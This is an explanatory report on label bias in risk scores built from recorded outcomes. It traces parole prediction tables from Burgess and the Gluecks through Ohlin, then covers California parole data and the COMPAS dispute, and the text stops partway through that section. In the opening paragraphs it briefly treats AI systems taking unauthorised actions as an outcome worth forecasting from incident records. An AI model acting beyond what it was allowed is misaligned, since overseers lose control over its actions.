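# Label bias in forecasting risky behaviour from historical outcome records

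## How a risk score is built from past outcomes

A risk score is a number used to rank cases by how likely an unwanted event is, such as a loan default, a return to hospital, or a new crime by someone just released from prison. To build one, a statistician collects past cases with known outcomes, finds which facts tended to accompany the bad outcomes, and combines those facts into a score for each new case. American sociologists began doing this in the 1920s for parole, which is supervised release before the end of a sentence. A person who breaks the conditions of parole can be sent back to prison. People who want to forecast misbehaviour by AI systems from past incident reports now face much the same task, with newer and sparser records.

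In both fields, the recorded outcome is what someone noticed and wrote down, which can differ from what actually happened. Label bias arises when this gap is wider for some kinds of case than for others, because a score fitted to the records reproduces the difference. The parole work is a good example, partly because the researchers published their tables in full, so anyone can redo the calculations.

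### Outcomes, labels and rates

The *true outcome* is what the forecaster wants to predict, such as whether a paroled man commits a new crime or whether an AI system takes an unauthorised action. The *label*, which the parole literature calls the criterion, is the recorded outcome to which the statistician fits the score. *Glueck Method of Parole Prediction Applied to 1,861 Cases of Burglars* (Hakeem, 1945) describes the two grades of failure used in Illinois. A major violation was a new crime committed on parole. A minor or technical violation was a breach of the parole rules, such as riding in an automobile without permission or failing to send in the monthly report. A man with neither on file counted as a success, and a violation went on file only after an official had found out about it and acted.

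A *proxy* is a recorded quantity used in place of the true outcome, such as arrest in place of offending. A *predictor* is a fact or rating known before the outcome and used to compute the score, such as age, previous convictions, work history, or a prison officer's opinion of a prisoner's conduct.

The *base rate* is how often the event occurs in the population of interest. A score has to be more accurate than predictions made from the base rate alone, which is harder than it sounds. Gottfredson and Gottfredson (1979) give an example in *Screening for Risk*, a comparison of methods for prison administrators. If 20% of parolees fail, predicting success for every man is right 80% of the time, so a device that is right 78% of the time is less accurate than that. They also point out that nobody can know the true base rate of parole violation, because boards do not parole everybody. Researchers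 can compute only the rate of known violations by paroled men.

The *detection rate* is the share of true failures that are recorded as failures. In *Prediction Methods and Parole*, a study of Minnesota parolees, Vold (1931) put this problem first among his criticisms of the earliest Illinois work, because a man who breaks parole without officials noticing is recorded as a non-violator. In 1915 Robert Gault had combined the official parole reports of eighteen states, covering 38,593 men. He found that 17.4% were listed as violators and concluded that 80% of paroled men become law-abiding citizens, an inference Vold called utterly unwarranted. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck of Harvard traced 510 former inmates of the Massachusetts Reformatory through the years after their release and found that 80% had gone on committing crimes. The two studies covered different men over different periods, so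 the gap between their figures does not measure detection alone. Still, some of the men in Gault's 80% had failed without it being recorded, and nobody can say how many.

The statistician sees only the recorded failure rate, *r*. If a share *p* of a group truly fails, and officials detect a share *d* of those failures and never record a failure by mistake, then *r* = *dp*. If officials also wrongly record a share *f* of the men who did not fail as failures, then *r* = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

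### Random error, label bias and missing outcomes

Random label error is the mildest fault a record can have. The mistakes don't depend on who the person is, as when a clerk misfiles a report or an officer is on leave the week a parolee disappears. Suppose officials catch 45% of failures in every group. All the recorded rates will be too low and the differences between groups will shrink, but the riskier group will still have the higher recorded rate, and with enough cases a statistician will detect the difference. False records of failure at the same rate in every group don't change the order either, so long as officials record a failure more often for people who failed than for people who didn't.

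Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that depends on the characteristics of the case. Suppose that 200 men reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000 parolees. Officers watch the second group more closely, so they detect 30% of the reoffending in the first group and 60% in the second. They record 60 failures in the first group and 120 in the second, which gives rates of 6% and 12%, although the true rate is 20% in both. A statistician who fits a score to these records will rate men in the second group at double the risk. If he tests the score on the next 2,000 parolees, whose officers keep records in the same way, it will look accurate because the recorded rates will again be about 6% and 12%.

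Other tests against the recorded outcomes also fail to detect the bias. One common test picks a recorded failure and a recorded success at random and measures how often the failure had the worse score, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 50%. This one gets 59% against the recorded outcomes, but exactly 50% against the true ones. Collecting more files does not help, because it narrows the margin of error around 6% and 12% and makes the false difference look increasingly certain. Nobody can tell from the two recorded rates how they arose, because the files would look exactly the same if the true rates had been 12% and 24% and officers had caught half of the reoffending in both groups.

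When an outcome is missing, the case has no label at all. Between 1922 and 1927, by Vold's count from the official reports, Minnesota paroled 35.8% of the men it admitted to its reformatory and 32.4% of those it admitted to its state prison. No file records how the other two thirds would have behaved on parole. Statisticians call outcomes *selective labels* when they exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. How much the missing outcomes distort a risk score depends on how the board chose whom to parole. Suppose it paroles heavy drinkers only when a sober relative will take them in, but nobody records the relative. The files will show drinkers doing rather well, and a later board that relies on those files will release drinkers who have nowhere to go.

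A record can be coded consistently and still be wrong. Vold reread 200 of his case files eight weeks after first coding them, and had a second investigator code 63 of the same files independently. "Outcome on parole" was the most consistent of all his categories. This suggests that the coders made few mistakes, but it has no bearing on label bias, because two careful readers will agree about an entry that was wrong when the officer made it.

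### From prison files to an experience table

Before prediction tables were introduced, parole boards had plenty of information but no rule for combining it. In 1911, Minnesota's board resolved to consider a prisoner's conduct in the institution, his history and character, the nature of his crime, and the probability that he would live correctly at liberty. Twenty years later, Vold noted that the board had never stated how much weight to give any of these factors.

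In a study published in 1923, Sam Warner tried to find out which items of information mattered. He tabulated some sixty items from 680 Massachusetts Reformatory files, which covered 300 parole successes, 300 violators and 80 men who had not received parole. He thought that nothing the board was then ignoring would improve its choices, except the report of the alienist (the psychiatrist).

Parole prediction began with Hornell Hart's reply to Warner a few months later. Warner had looked at the percentages and found the differences small; Hart tested whether they could be due to chance. None of the 300 successes had reported a mother who had been arrested or jailed, while twelve of the violators (4%) had. If the item had nothing to do with outcome, the chance of all twelve being violators would be about one in 4,000. Such an item is useless on its own because it applies to so few people, but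 Hart argued that weak items could be useful together. He proposed combining them into a single score and telling the board what had happened to earlier men with the same score. For example, 19% of those with 93 points had violated parole, compared with 80% of those with 21 points. He believed that the Reformatory could halve its violation rate with data it already had.

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, put the idea into practice in 1928. He took the files of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois institutions, and coded every man on 21 items, including type of offence, number of associates in the crime, nationality, previous record and work record. He then divided each item into subclasses and computed the parole violation rate in each subclass. At Joliet prison, where the overall rate was 28.4%, the rate was 44.4% for men with no previous work record,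 30.3% for casual workers, 24.3% for irregular workers and 12.2% for regular workers.

A man got one point for each item on which he belonged to a subclass with a violation rate below his institution's average, and nothing otherwise. At Joliet, for example, regular and irregular workers earned a point for work, but casual workers and men with no work record did not. The total could run from 0 to 21. Burgess then grouped the men by total and computed the share of violators in each group. The result is an *experience table*, which gives the past failure rate of each score group as the forecast for new men with that score. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955), a history of the first thirty years of this work, compares the method to that of a life insurer who tabulates deaths by age and projects the rates forward.

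The table below covers the 1,000 Joliet men. The last column gives the number of violators, calculated for this report from Burgess's percentages.

| Points | Men | Minor violators (%) | Major violators (%) | All violators (%) | Violators (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 13 | 91 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 8 |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 16 |
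| 11 | 110 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 22.7 | 25 |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3 | 14.8 | 34.1 | 30 |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 43.9 | 126 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4 | 43.7 | 67.1 | 57 |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0 | 64.0 | 76.0 | 19 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 28.5 | 285 |

The rates rise at every step from 1.5% to 76%. Hart was right that no single item could have separated the men nearly as well.

The obvious complaint about Burgess's method was that it gave every item the same weight. The Gluecks, working at the same time on their Massachusetts men, first dropped weak items using the coefficient of contingency, which is zero when an item and the outcome are unrelated and rises as the relation gets stronger. Then, instead of awarding points, they scored each man by adding up the failure rates of all the subclasses he belonged to, so a higher score meant a higher risk of failure. Their label also differed from Burgess's, because they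 followed the men for five years after parole had ended. In a table built on seven items, 7.1% of the men in the lowest score group were total failures, compared with 82.8% in the highest group and 63.3% overall.

Hakeem's later study of 1,861 white Illinois burglars followed the Gluecks' procedure closely. Of the 23 items he began with, 21 had some relation to parole outcome, but in the first step he dropped the 17 with coefficients of .21 or less. The strongest of the remaining six, with a coefficient of .31, was a prognosis written by the prison's own psychiatrists and sociologists.

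In Vold's Minnesota prison data, for example, the average violation rate was 24.7%. The rate was 24.9% for men whose earlier record consisted of an arrest, probation or a fine, and 51.4% for men who had served one major and one minor term. Burgess's rule gives both groups zero for criminal record because their rates are above average, even though the first group's is only 0.2 percentage points above. The Gluecks' rule uses each group's rate as its score for that factor, so the first group gets 24.9 and the second 51.4.

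Vold found that the choice between Burgess's method and the Gluecks' hardly mattered. He had coded 1,192 men, 542 from the prison and 650 from the reformatory, and divided them at random into halves. He scored the 597 men in one half by both methods, using the same seventeen items. The two sets of scores had a correlation of .92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. (Later accounts sometimes wrongly attribute this figure to all 1,192 men.) Vold then dropped the Gluecks' method, noting that it took two people and an adding machine, while one person could do Burgess's quickly.

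He also built a table for the prison from the seventeen items with the lowest coefficients. The violation rate still ran from 2.8% among the best-scoring men to 56.1% among the worst. The seventeen best items separated the men more sharply, with rates from zero to 71.9%, but the weakest items did surprisingly well. This is probably because the items overlap. A man with a steady job is also more likely to have a family and a settled address, so his total does not change much when one item gains or loses weight, and even a weak item carries some information about the stronger ones.

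Later research found little benefit in more elaborate ways of choosing weights. Schuessler reports that Bernard Kirby used least squares, which finds the weights that minimise the total squared error, on 455 federal parolees and got a table slightly better than one with arbitrary weights. Gottfredson and Gottfredson (1979) cite several comparisons in which simple methods did as well as sophisticated ones on new cases, or better.

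Lloyd Ohlin, a sociologist in the Illinois prison service, found that twelve items predicted as efficiently as Burgess's 21, and by the time Schuessler wrote, the Illinois State Prison was using a twelve-item table. Ohlin also refined Burgess's scoring rule slightly. A man's score was the number of items on which he fell in a favourable subclass minus the number on which he fell in an unfavourable one. An unfavourable item therefore subtracted a point instead of adding none, and a neutral subclass didn't affect the score. Clark Tibbitts had already used part of this approach in 1931, when he ignored subclasses whose rates were within five percentage points of the average. Under such a rule, the Minnesota man at 24.9% would no longer lose out over a difference of a fifth of a percentage point.

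### How much a table improves on the base rate

In 1949 Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan proposed the index of predictive efficiency, the percentage by which a table reduces the number of forecasting errors. The baseline is the number of errors made by predicting the most common outcome for every man, which is the best a forecaster can do without a table. A forecaster with a table instead predicts the most common outcome in each man's score group. By this measure, a table that runs from 1.5% to 76% can be less powerful than its range suggests.

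At Joliet, 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so predicting success for everyone produces 285 errors. The table changes the forecast only in the two bottom rows, where more than half the men failed. The forecaster predicts failure for the 110 men in those rows and is right about 76 and wrong about 34. He still predicts success for the men in the seven rows above, 209 of whom violated parole. That makes 243 errors in total, 42 (14.7%) fewer than before.

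The Joliet table is typical. Ohlin and Duncan applied the index to 22 published tables and, as Schuessler reports, found an average reduction of 16%. He attributes the small reduction to the crowding of men into score groups whose failure rates are close to the average, and the Joliet figures support this explanation. More than half of the 243 remaining errors come from the 287 men with 7 to 9 points. Fewer than half of these men (43.9%) violated, so the forecaster has to predict success for all of them and is wrong 126 times. By the same arithmetic, Vold's table for all 1,192 Minnesota men reduces errors by only 6.5%, from 260 to 243, because the bottom group was the only one in which more than half the men failed.

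The index sets a strict standard, and in one way an unfair one, because it gives a table credit only for changing a forecast. A parole board can use a ranking even where it would not predict failure. At Joliet, four of the 208 men with 14 points or more were violators, compared with 202 of the 397 men with 9 points or fewer. The lower-scoring group made up two fifths of the men but included 71% of all the violators. If one violator and one non-violator are picked at random, the table ranks them correctly about 79% of the time. Gottfredson and Gottfredson preferred a successor to the index, the Mean Cost Rating, which is in effect this ranking test rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Joliet table would score about 0.59.

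All these figures overstate the table's accuracy, because they measure how well it fits the men it was built from. Burgess used the same 1,000 Joliet outcomes to decide which subclasses earned a point and then to calculate the violation rates. Any group of men has patterns that the next group will lack, and a rule fitted to those patterns will seem more accurate than it is. Gottfredson and Gottfredson call this overfitting, and they call the loss of accuracy on new cases shrinkage. They add that the problem is worst with small samples and closely fitted rules. The remedy is to build the table on one sample and test it on another.

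Vold made an early attempt at that by sorting the men in each half of his sample into seven score groups and comparing the two halves' violation rates. In six of the seven groups, the rates were within four percentage points of each other. In the lowest group, which had only 42 men in one half and 47 in the other, the rates were 52.4% and 66.0%. The agreement is decent, but the test was not quite independent because Vold had used all 1,192 men to choose his seventeen items and set his average.

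A test of this kind detects only overfitting, because both halves came from the same files, kept by the same parole department over the same five years. If Minnesota's agents had overlooked violations by farm boys and been quick to act on those by drifters, both halves would have contained the same bias and the two tables would still have agreed. A sample from later years is a harder test, since tables become less accurate over time, but it too would miss the bias for as long as the officials kept the same habits.

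### Tables against personal judgment

Although the tables removed only about 15% of the errors, people preferred them largely because the alternative, somebody's opinion of the man, was worse. Where researchers kept such opinions and later checked them, the results were poor.

Ferris Laune thought that prisoners would know things about each other that no file contained. In 1934 he asked several inmates for their hunches about the parole prospects of 150 men they knew. The raters agreed fairly well, with correlations between .34 and .62, and their hunches also correlated with the Burgess scores, at .34 to .54. The 150 men were still in prison, so nobody could yet check the hunches. By 1950, 110 of the men had a parole record, and Ohlin and Richard Lawrence compared the hunches with those records. According to Schuessler, the hunches did not do quite as well as the Burgess method, and neither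 did much better than predicting from the overall rate.

*Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (Carroll, Wiener and colleagues, 1982) studied 1,035 parole hearings held in Pennsylvania between October 1977 and May 1978. A member of the parole board interviewed each prisoner and immediately afterwards filled in a questionnaire, rating, among other things, his prognosis under supervision, his risk of future crime and his potential for assault. These ratings fed into real decisions, since the full board almost never overturned the interviewer. The researchers then tracked, for one year, the 838 men paroled in the state.

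In that year the courts convicted 10.5% of the men of a new crime, and the board counted 25.5% as failures of any kind. Carroll and colleagues compared seven judgments, including the institution's recommendation and the parole decision itself, with four outcomes: failure as the board defined it, a new conviction, a technical violation and absconding. No judgment had a statistically significant correlation with any outcome, and the largest correlation was .06. The interviewers' only success was among the 88 men with new convictions, where those they had rated as potentially assaultive tended to have committed the more serious crimes, with a correlation of .27.

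One reason for the failure seems to be that the interviewers relied on conduct in prison. Men who broke prison rules went on to break parole rules, but they were no more likely than others to have a new crime on record.

Formulas did better, though not by much. For overall failure, the board's research staff found three predictors: a property offence, a long record of convictions and non-criminal misconduct in the last year of imprisonment. Together they had a correlation of .22 with the outcome. Models for the separate outcomes reached .18 for new crimes, .23 for technical violations and .26 for absconding. These figures too come from the cases used to produce the formulas, and for the separate outcomes the researchers had well over a hundred variables to choose from, so some of that correlation must be due to chance. None of the models made appreciably more correct forecasts than predicting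 success for every man would have, which in Ohlin and Duncan's terms means an efficiency of about zero. The evidence is firmer for the federal parole commission's Salient Factor Score, a nine-item scale in the Burgess tradition, which had a correlation of about .3 with parole success both in the sample used to build it and in a new one.

The follow-up may understate how well the interviewers predicted. It left out 34% of the men they had given a poor prognosis, against 10% of the rest, mostly because the board had not released them on parole in the state. This narrows the range of cases on which the interviewers' judgment could be tested. But two thirds of the men with a poor prognosis were released, so if the ratings had any predictive value, it should still have shown in the results. Officers may also have supervised the risky men more closely and so kept them out of trouble, which would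 make a correct prediction look wrong. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but find little support for it in other research.

Accuracy was only part of a table's appeal. Two men with the same record get the same figure, whoever interviews them, and anyone can check how it was calculated. Pennsylvania's board adopted written guidelines after the study more for fairness and accountability than for the modest gain in prediction.

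The comparison between tables and people also favours the table, because both are marked against the record and the table was fitted to it, while the interviewers were judging the men themselves. Carroll and colleagues concede that a recorded violation, above all a technical one, "may say more about the parole officer than about the parolee", since an officer can watch one man more closely than another and be quicker to bring charges. In the example of the two groups of 1,000, a judge who correctly sees that both groups are equally dangerous gets 50% on the ranking test, while the score that has picked up the officers' habits gets 59%. Nobody can tell from the follow-up how much of the gap in Pennsylvania arose in this way, because its only measure of what the men did is what the authorities found out.

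## How officials' judgments entered the parole records

In Illinois, the statistician learned what the authorities had found out about a man on parole from a single document, the parole violation warrant, which ordered his return to prison. The parole authorities issued it at his parole agent's request. In the prediction tables, the statistician counted a man as a failure if he had a warrant on file and as a success if he finished parole without one.

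### Why Illinois counted warrants

Ohlin considered two other outcomes before settling on the warrant in 1951. He thought the ideal was the man's whole adjustment on parole, including his family life, his work and how he spent his free time, but measuring that would have taken a lot of money and trained staff. Agents already wrote reports on their men, but some saw their men far more often than others did, and they disagreed about what counted as good adjustment.

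The other candidate was continued crime, whether or not the police knew about it. The Gluecks had tried to measure this in Massachusetts. They won the confidence of some former parolees, who admitted to offences that appeared in no official record. They also found petty offences that the authorities had known about but overlooked to give the man another chance. Ohlin agreed that such a measure would be very useful but thought it too expensive for routine work. He also doubted that even the Gluecks had found every offence.

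The warrant was easy to code. Once the parole was over, the prediction worker checked the file for a warrant and, if there was one, looked up the reason and entered a major or a minor violation. Ohlin saw it as an advantage that the worker didn't have to judge how well the man had done, because the parole authorities had already taken everything into account when they decided whether to issue a warrant. The recorded outcome still depended on the authorities' judgment, but the table included only the result.

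Ohlin acknowledged that a system fitted to warrants picks out the men who will be official "trouble cases" during their parole. Agents asked for warrants when they had evidence of a crime, but also when a man was rebellious, or had gone back to his old associates and they suspected the worst. Some asked for one because they thought the prison was better equipped to treat a man's mental or physical defect, and he was then listed in the table as a failure, just as a burglar was.

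Even coding the outcomes took some judgment. When Vold recoded the outcomes of 198 Minnesota parolees, he moved only six of them between success and failure. But of the 14 men he had first coded as minor violators, he coded only seven that way the second time, with six now coded as major violators and one as a success. It was clear enough from the file that a man had gone back to prison, but harder to tell why.

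### How an agent's choices became a man's outcome

A man who misbehaved on parole could still be recorded as a success if his agent took no action. Ohlin noted that agents often overlooked small infractions if they thought a man might still settle down, and that they generally asked for a warrant only after everything else had failed. Some men were therefore discharged without ever having coped very well. Where supervision was poor, agents knew little about what their men were doing, and even more were recorded as successes.

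Suspicion had the opposite effect. An agent who believed that a man had returned to crime could have him sent back to prison for breaking a rule, without proof of any new offence. The man was then recorded in the table as a minor violator, whether the agent was right or the man had perhaps only missed a report or kept bad company.

Suppose that half the men on each of two caseloads break a parole rule. One agent notices 40% of the rule-breakers and asks for a warrant in half of those cases, so 10% of his men are recorded as failures. The other agent, who visits more often and is stricter, notices 80% and asks for a warrant in three quarters of those cases, so 30% of his men are recorded as failures. The detection rate *d* is therefore the share of rule-breakers an agent notices multiplied by the share of those he acts on. The size of his caseload mainly affects the share he notices, while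 the share he acts on depends more on his temperament and his opinion of the man.

These differences in strictness become label bias when strict and lenient agents supervise different kinds of men. If the department assigned men to agents at random, the differences would only add noise. One of the Illinois items was the type of community a man had lived in before his offence. If the strict agents worked in Chicago and the lenient ones in the farm counties, city men would have a higher recorded violation rate than farm men even if they behaved no worse.

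### New crimes and broken rules in Ohlin's table

Ohlin's table covers 4,941 paroles from the Joliet-Stateville and Menard prisons between 1940 and 1945. Each score is the number of favourable items minus the number of unfavourable ones, and the percentages come from the counts he published.

| Score | Men | Minor violators | Major violators | All violators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 120 | 2 (1.7%) | 1 (0.8%) | 2.5 |
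| 4 | 161 | 9 (5.6%) | 3 (1.9%) | 7.5 |
| 3 | 343 | 26 (7.6%) | 9 (2.6%) | 10.2 |
| 2 | 553 | 56 (10.1%) | 42 (7.6%) | 17.7 |
| 1 | 929 | 91 (9.8%) | 89 (9.6%) | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1,241 | 204 (16.4%) | 161 (13.0%) | 29.4 |
| −1 | 940 | 231 (24.6%) | 142 (15.1%) | 39.7 |
| −2 | 447 | 121 (27.1%) | 87 (19.5%) | 46.5 |
| −3 and −4 | 191 | 64 (33.5%) | 42 (22.0%) | 55.5 |
| −5 and −6 | 16 | 10 (62.5%) | 2 (12.5%) | 75.0 |
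| All | 4,941 | 814 (16.5%) | 578 (11.7%) | 28.2 |

Of the 1,392 violators, 814 (58%) were minor violators, so an agent had a good deal of choice in most of the failures that the table predicts.

The score also predicted new crimes. Of the 1,594 men who scored below zero, 17.1% were major violators, compared with 6.8% of the 2,106 men who scored above zero. For minor violations, the figures were 26.7% and 8.7%, a slightly wider gap. On the ranking test, the score got 67% for major violators and 69% for minor ones.

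The table would have been much less useful to a board that cared only about new crimes than its last column suggests. The 75% failure rate in the worst group comes from 16 men, ten of whom had broken rules and two of whom had committed new crimes. Their new-crime rate was therefore 12.5%, a little below the rate for men who scored zero. No group had a new-crime rate above 22%, so a forecaster predicting new crimes would say "no" for every man, as he would have done without the table. By contrast, in the lowest group of Burgess's Joliet table from the 1920s, major violators far outnumbered minor ones. Ohlin attributed the change to parole authorities who had come to take repeated rule-breaking more seriously.

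We cannot tell from the counts how many of the rule-breakers would have gone on to commit a crime, because agents sent them back to prison before they could commit one on parole. If agents had never sent anyone back for breaking rules, between 17.1% and 43.9% of low scorers would have had a recorded new crime. The lower limit assumes that none of the minor violators would have gone on to have one, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would. For men who scored above zero, the limits are 6.8% and 15.6%.

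These ranges don't overlap, so early returns alone cannot account for the difference between high and low scorers, but they leave its size very uncertain. The low scorers might have been only a tenth more likely than the high scorers to have a new crime on record, or more than six times as likely.

Unequal detection could account for the whole difference between the recorded rates of 17.1% and 6.8%. If the authorities were two and a half times as likely to catch a low scorer who committed a crime as a high scorer who did, two groups that behaved identically could have produced those rates. The Illinois figures give no evidence of such a large difference in detection, but they don't rule it out.

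### Predictors that were already verdicts

Officials' opinions also entered the tables as predictors, though some of Ohlin's twelve items were matters of record, such as the sentence or the number of associates in the crime. Family interest was a count of letters and visits. A prisoner's family was "very active" if he got at least five letters a month from relatives, with each visit counting as two letters. The violation rate was 5% for these men and 40% for men who heard from nobody.

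Other items recorded somebody's judgment of the man, including the quality of his childhood home, his personality, his psychiatric prognosis, and whether he had an adequate job to go to. The boldest of these judgments was "social type", for which a sociologist placed the man in one of ten classes according to how conventional society regarded him, or would if it knew him. An "erring citizen" was a reliable older man who had slipped once. A "ne'er-do-well" seldom looked for work and had a bad local reputation, and a "floater" drifted around the country on freight trains, picking up vagrancy charges.

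Social type was one of the most useful items in the table. None of the erring citizens violated parole, and only 3% of the "marginally delinquent" did, compared with 39% of the floaters, 44% of the "drunkards" and 48% of the drug addicts. A floater lost a point, but a ne'er-do-well didn't, because his class, with a violation rate of 34% against an average of 28%, failed Ohlin's statistical tests.

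Men whose parole job the sociologist considered inadequate had the highest rate of any class on any item, 65%. A man could get this rating because he had only vague leads, or because the job he had arranged didn't suit his work history, his intelligence or his social type. A poor opinion of a man could therefore take two points off his score, one for his social type and another for a job that didn't fit it.

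Ohlin tested how consistently people made these judgments by having a sample of the cases classified again. The two classifications agreed in 90% of cases for the parole job and 83% for social type, the lowest agreement for any of the twelve items. He kept social type anyway because it separated successes from failures so well.

Vold was much less consistent on a similar item. He sorted his Minnesota men into nine social types, from "responsible and substantial citizen" down to "city tough", and when he went through the files again he gave the same classification in only 50.5% of cases. Of the 29 men he had first called respected workmen, he put 15 in the same class again and called nine ne'er-do-wells. One class, the "weak character", was probably hard to apply because its description was so vague. It covered young men from poor families who were not especially vicious, "just 'nothing there'".

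He took his nine types from descriptive phrases in the parole records, so when he classified a man as a ne'er-do-well, he was partly coding an official's earlier opinion of that man. The Illinois sociologists did interview the men themselves, which may be one reason their classifications were more consistent. Either way, agreement between two classifications shows only that people can apply the classes consistently, not why floaters fail more often than farmers.

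Ohlin's explanation was that people come to see themselves as others see them, so a man whom respectable people treat as a floater tends to go on behaving like one. A simpler possibility is that the sociologists noticed something real about the men, such as a drinking habit, that would have got them into trouble under any agent. Or the agents may have shared the sociologists' opinion of floaters and been quicker to send them back. All three would produce the same violation rates, so the rates can't show whether the score predicts the men's behaviour or the agents' opinion of them.

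### Criterion contamination

Psychologists who study employment tests call this last problem *criterion contamination*. It arises when the person who decides the outcome knows, or shares, the judgments used as predictors. The standard example is a foreman who sees new workers' test scores before he rates their work. If the scores influence his ratings, the test will seem to predict good work even if it does not.

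Predictions could have affected the parole records in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven. The parole board clearly saw the predictions. From 1933, a sociologist at each of the main Illinois prisons prepared a report on every applicant, giving his rating on each item, his score, his history and any trouble he was likely to have outside. The sociologist might warn, for example, that a man had become suspicious of a wife who no longer wrote to him. Ohlin explained that such warnings let the board attach special conditions to the parole. Each condition gave the man another rule he could break, so a prediction of trouble could make a minor violation more likely, although nobody counted how often it did.

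It is much less certain whether the agents knew the predictions. In 1951 Burgess and the criminologist Thorsten Sellin wrote that nobody had yet used prediction systematically in parole supervision, which counts against the idea that agents were acting on the scores. But an agent who had never seen a prediction report could still share the opinions behind it, such as a dislike of drifters or a belief that a man in an unsuitable job was bound to fail.

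Parole outcomes could also have contaminated the predictors. For new studies, Ohlin recommended a single sheet for each man, with space for both his class on every item and the outcome of his parole. Someone classifying old cases this way could know how a man had turned out before deciding what type he was. Vague items, such as social type, would be the most exposed, because a coder who is unsure between two classes is more easily influenced. There is no evidence that this happened in Illinois, but a coder who knew the outcomes could have made social type look more predictive than it was.

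The evidence on whether officials' opinions influenced the recorded outcomes is mixed. The prison staff's prognosis, Hakeem's strongest predictor, may have worked because the staff were good judges or because the parole authorities agreed with them. In Pennsylvania, the board members' ratings were almost unrelated to later outcomes, even though the same board decided who had failed. If the members' first impressions had influenced those decisions much, some correlation should have appeared, so contamination cannot be assumed without checking.

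### Ohlin's defence of the warrant

Ohlin disputed the criticism that warrants reflected agents' judgments more than parolees' behaviour. He argued that men who broke the rules were usually returning to crime or to criminal company, and that a good agent could tell. Agents missed some crimes and sent back many men who hadn't committed any, but he thought the number of warrants was probably a fair approximation of the amount of crime overall.

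This may be true of the total and still be badly wrong about the groups that a table compares. Suppose two groups of 1,000 men each include 200 who return to crime. In the first group, the agents miss half of them and send nobody back by mistake, so they issue 100 warrants. In the second, they catch all 200 and also send back 100 men who have only broken rules, so they issue 300. The total of 400 warrants matches the number of men who returned to crime, but the risk estimated from those warrants would be three times as high for the second group as for the first.

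Nobody in 1940s Illinois collected the figures needed to test this defence. The best evidence on how officials make such decisions comes from California sixty years later. In *Parole Violations and Revocations in California* (2009), Grattet, Petersilia and colleagues analysed the records of all 254,468 adults on parole in the state at any time in 2003 or 2004. The data covered each person's record, supervision, neighbourhood and parole agent. Unlike the older Illinois system, California's released most prisoners automatically and then put nearly all of them on parole.

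Of California's parolees, 66% went back to prison within three years, 27% after a new conviction and 39% for a technical or administrative violation. So 59% of returns involved no new conviction. This is almost the same as the share of minor violators in Illinois, but only by coincidence, because an administrative violation in California can be a new crime, as Grattet and colleagues point out. Even if the courts didn't convict a parolee, the parole board could return him to prison for up to a year, and it only had to find that he had more likely than not done what the agent alleged.

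The California figures partly support Ohlin. The board sent the parolee back in 73% of the 96,325 cases of alleged new crimes and about 85% of the 24,008 purely technical cases, so more than three quarters of the returns it ordered involved an alleged crime. Many of these were for drug use or possession, but over the two years the board also returned parolees for 246 homicides and 1,006 robberies. An analyst who excluded every return without a conviction would lose some very serious crimes, along with allegations never proved in court.

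The findings on supervision support his argument less. About a quarter of supervision in California was "minimum service", under which parolees saw an agent twice a year, reported mostly by post and took no drug tests. Grattet and colleagues compared these parolees with those under active supervision, adjusting for their records, personal characteristics and communities. Parolees under active supervision had two to three times the risk of a recorded technical violation (other than absconding) or a low-level crime, usually a drug offence. The difference was smaller for serious crimes.

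Some of this gap must be due to selection, since the state more closely supervised people it thought more dangerous, and the adjustment may not have removed all of the difference. But if the closely supervised parolees were just more dangerous, one would expect the gap to be at least as wide for serious crimes. It was widest for the violations that depend most on an agent looking for them and deciding to report them, such as failed drug tests, which can be recorded only if the parolee is tested.

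The agent's race and sex also mattered. People supervised by black agents had a lower risk of recorded technical violations and low-level crimes. Female agents recorded fewer low-level crimes than male agents, but male agents were more lenient towards parolees who had absconded. Neither race nor sex made any difference for the more serious crimes. An agent's age and length of service had no effect on any kind of violation, although parole staff had told the researchers that older agents were more tolerant.

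These differences appeared even though California's agents had limited freedom. The parole division estimated that the rules required them to refer 85% of violations to the board in 2005, though agents could still choose how hard to look for violations. Illinois agents in Ohlin's day seem to have had more freedom, so their personal standards may well have mattered more, but no one measured those standards.

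Differences between offices were mostly small at the reporting stage. After adjusting for the parolees and their communities, Grattet and colleagues found that the Los Angeles region reported fewer drug violations than other regions, but reported technical violations at the same rate. This only partly supports the belief of some people in the system that the overstretched region let lesser violations go.

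The board and the courts varied more in what they did with the reports. In Los Angeles, the board was more likely than elsewhere to return technical violators to prison and less likely to return absconders. Across the state, it left more people on parole when the prisons' reception centres were short of space. Black parolees were no more likely than others to have a technical violation on record, but the board was more likely to return them to prison for alleged crimes, even after the researchers adjusted for the charges and the parolees' previous records. The researchers caution that characteristics they didn't measure may explain part of this difference.

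Even the distinction between a new conviction and an administrative violation depended partly on prosecutors' workloads. In counties with more felony cases per prosecutor, the courts passed more of parolees' alleged crimes to the board. A robbery that would have counted as a new conviction elsewhere was more likely to enter the return figures as an administrative violation in those counties.

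## How to test whether recorded outcomes are biased

The parole researchers had almost nothing to compare their records with. Researchers today can use police files on crimes that never led to an arrest, surveys of crime victims, and surveys in which people report their own offences. They mostly study rearrest, the outcome American risk scores usually predict, to find out whether an arrest is equally good evidence of offending for black and white people.

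### Why checks against the record miss the bias

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, using data from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants as high-risk. ProPublica concluded from this higher *false positive rate* that the score was biased against black defendants. Critics replied that COMPAS passed two other tests, *predictive parity*, because police rearrested about the same share of high-rated defendants in both groups, and *calibration*, because the two groups' rearrest rates were also similar at each score.

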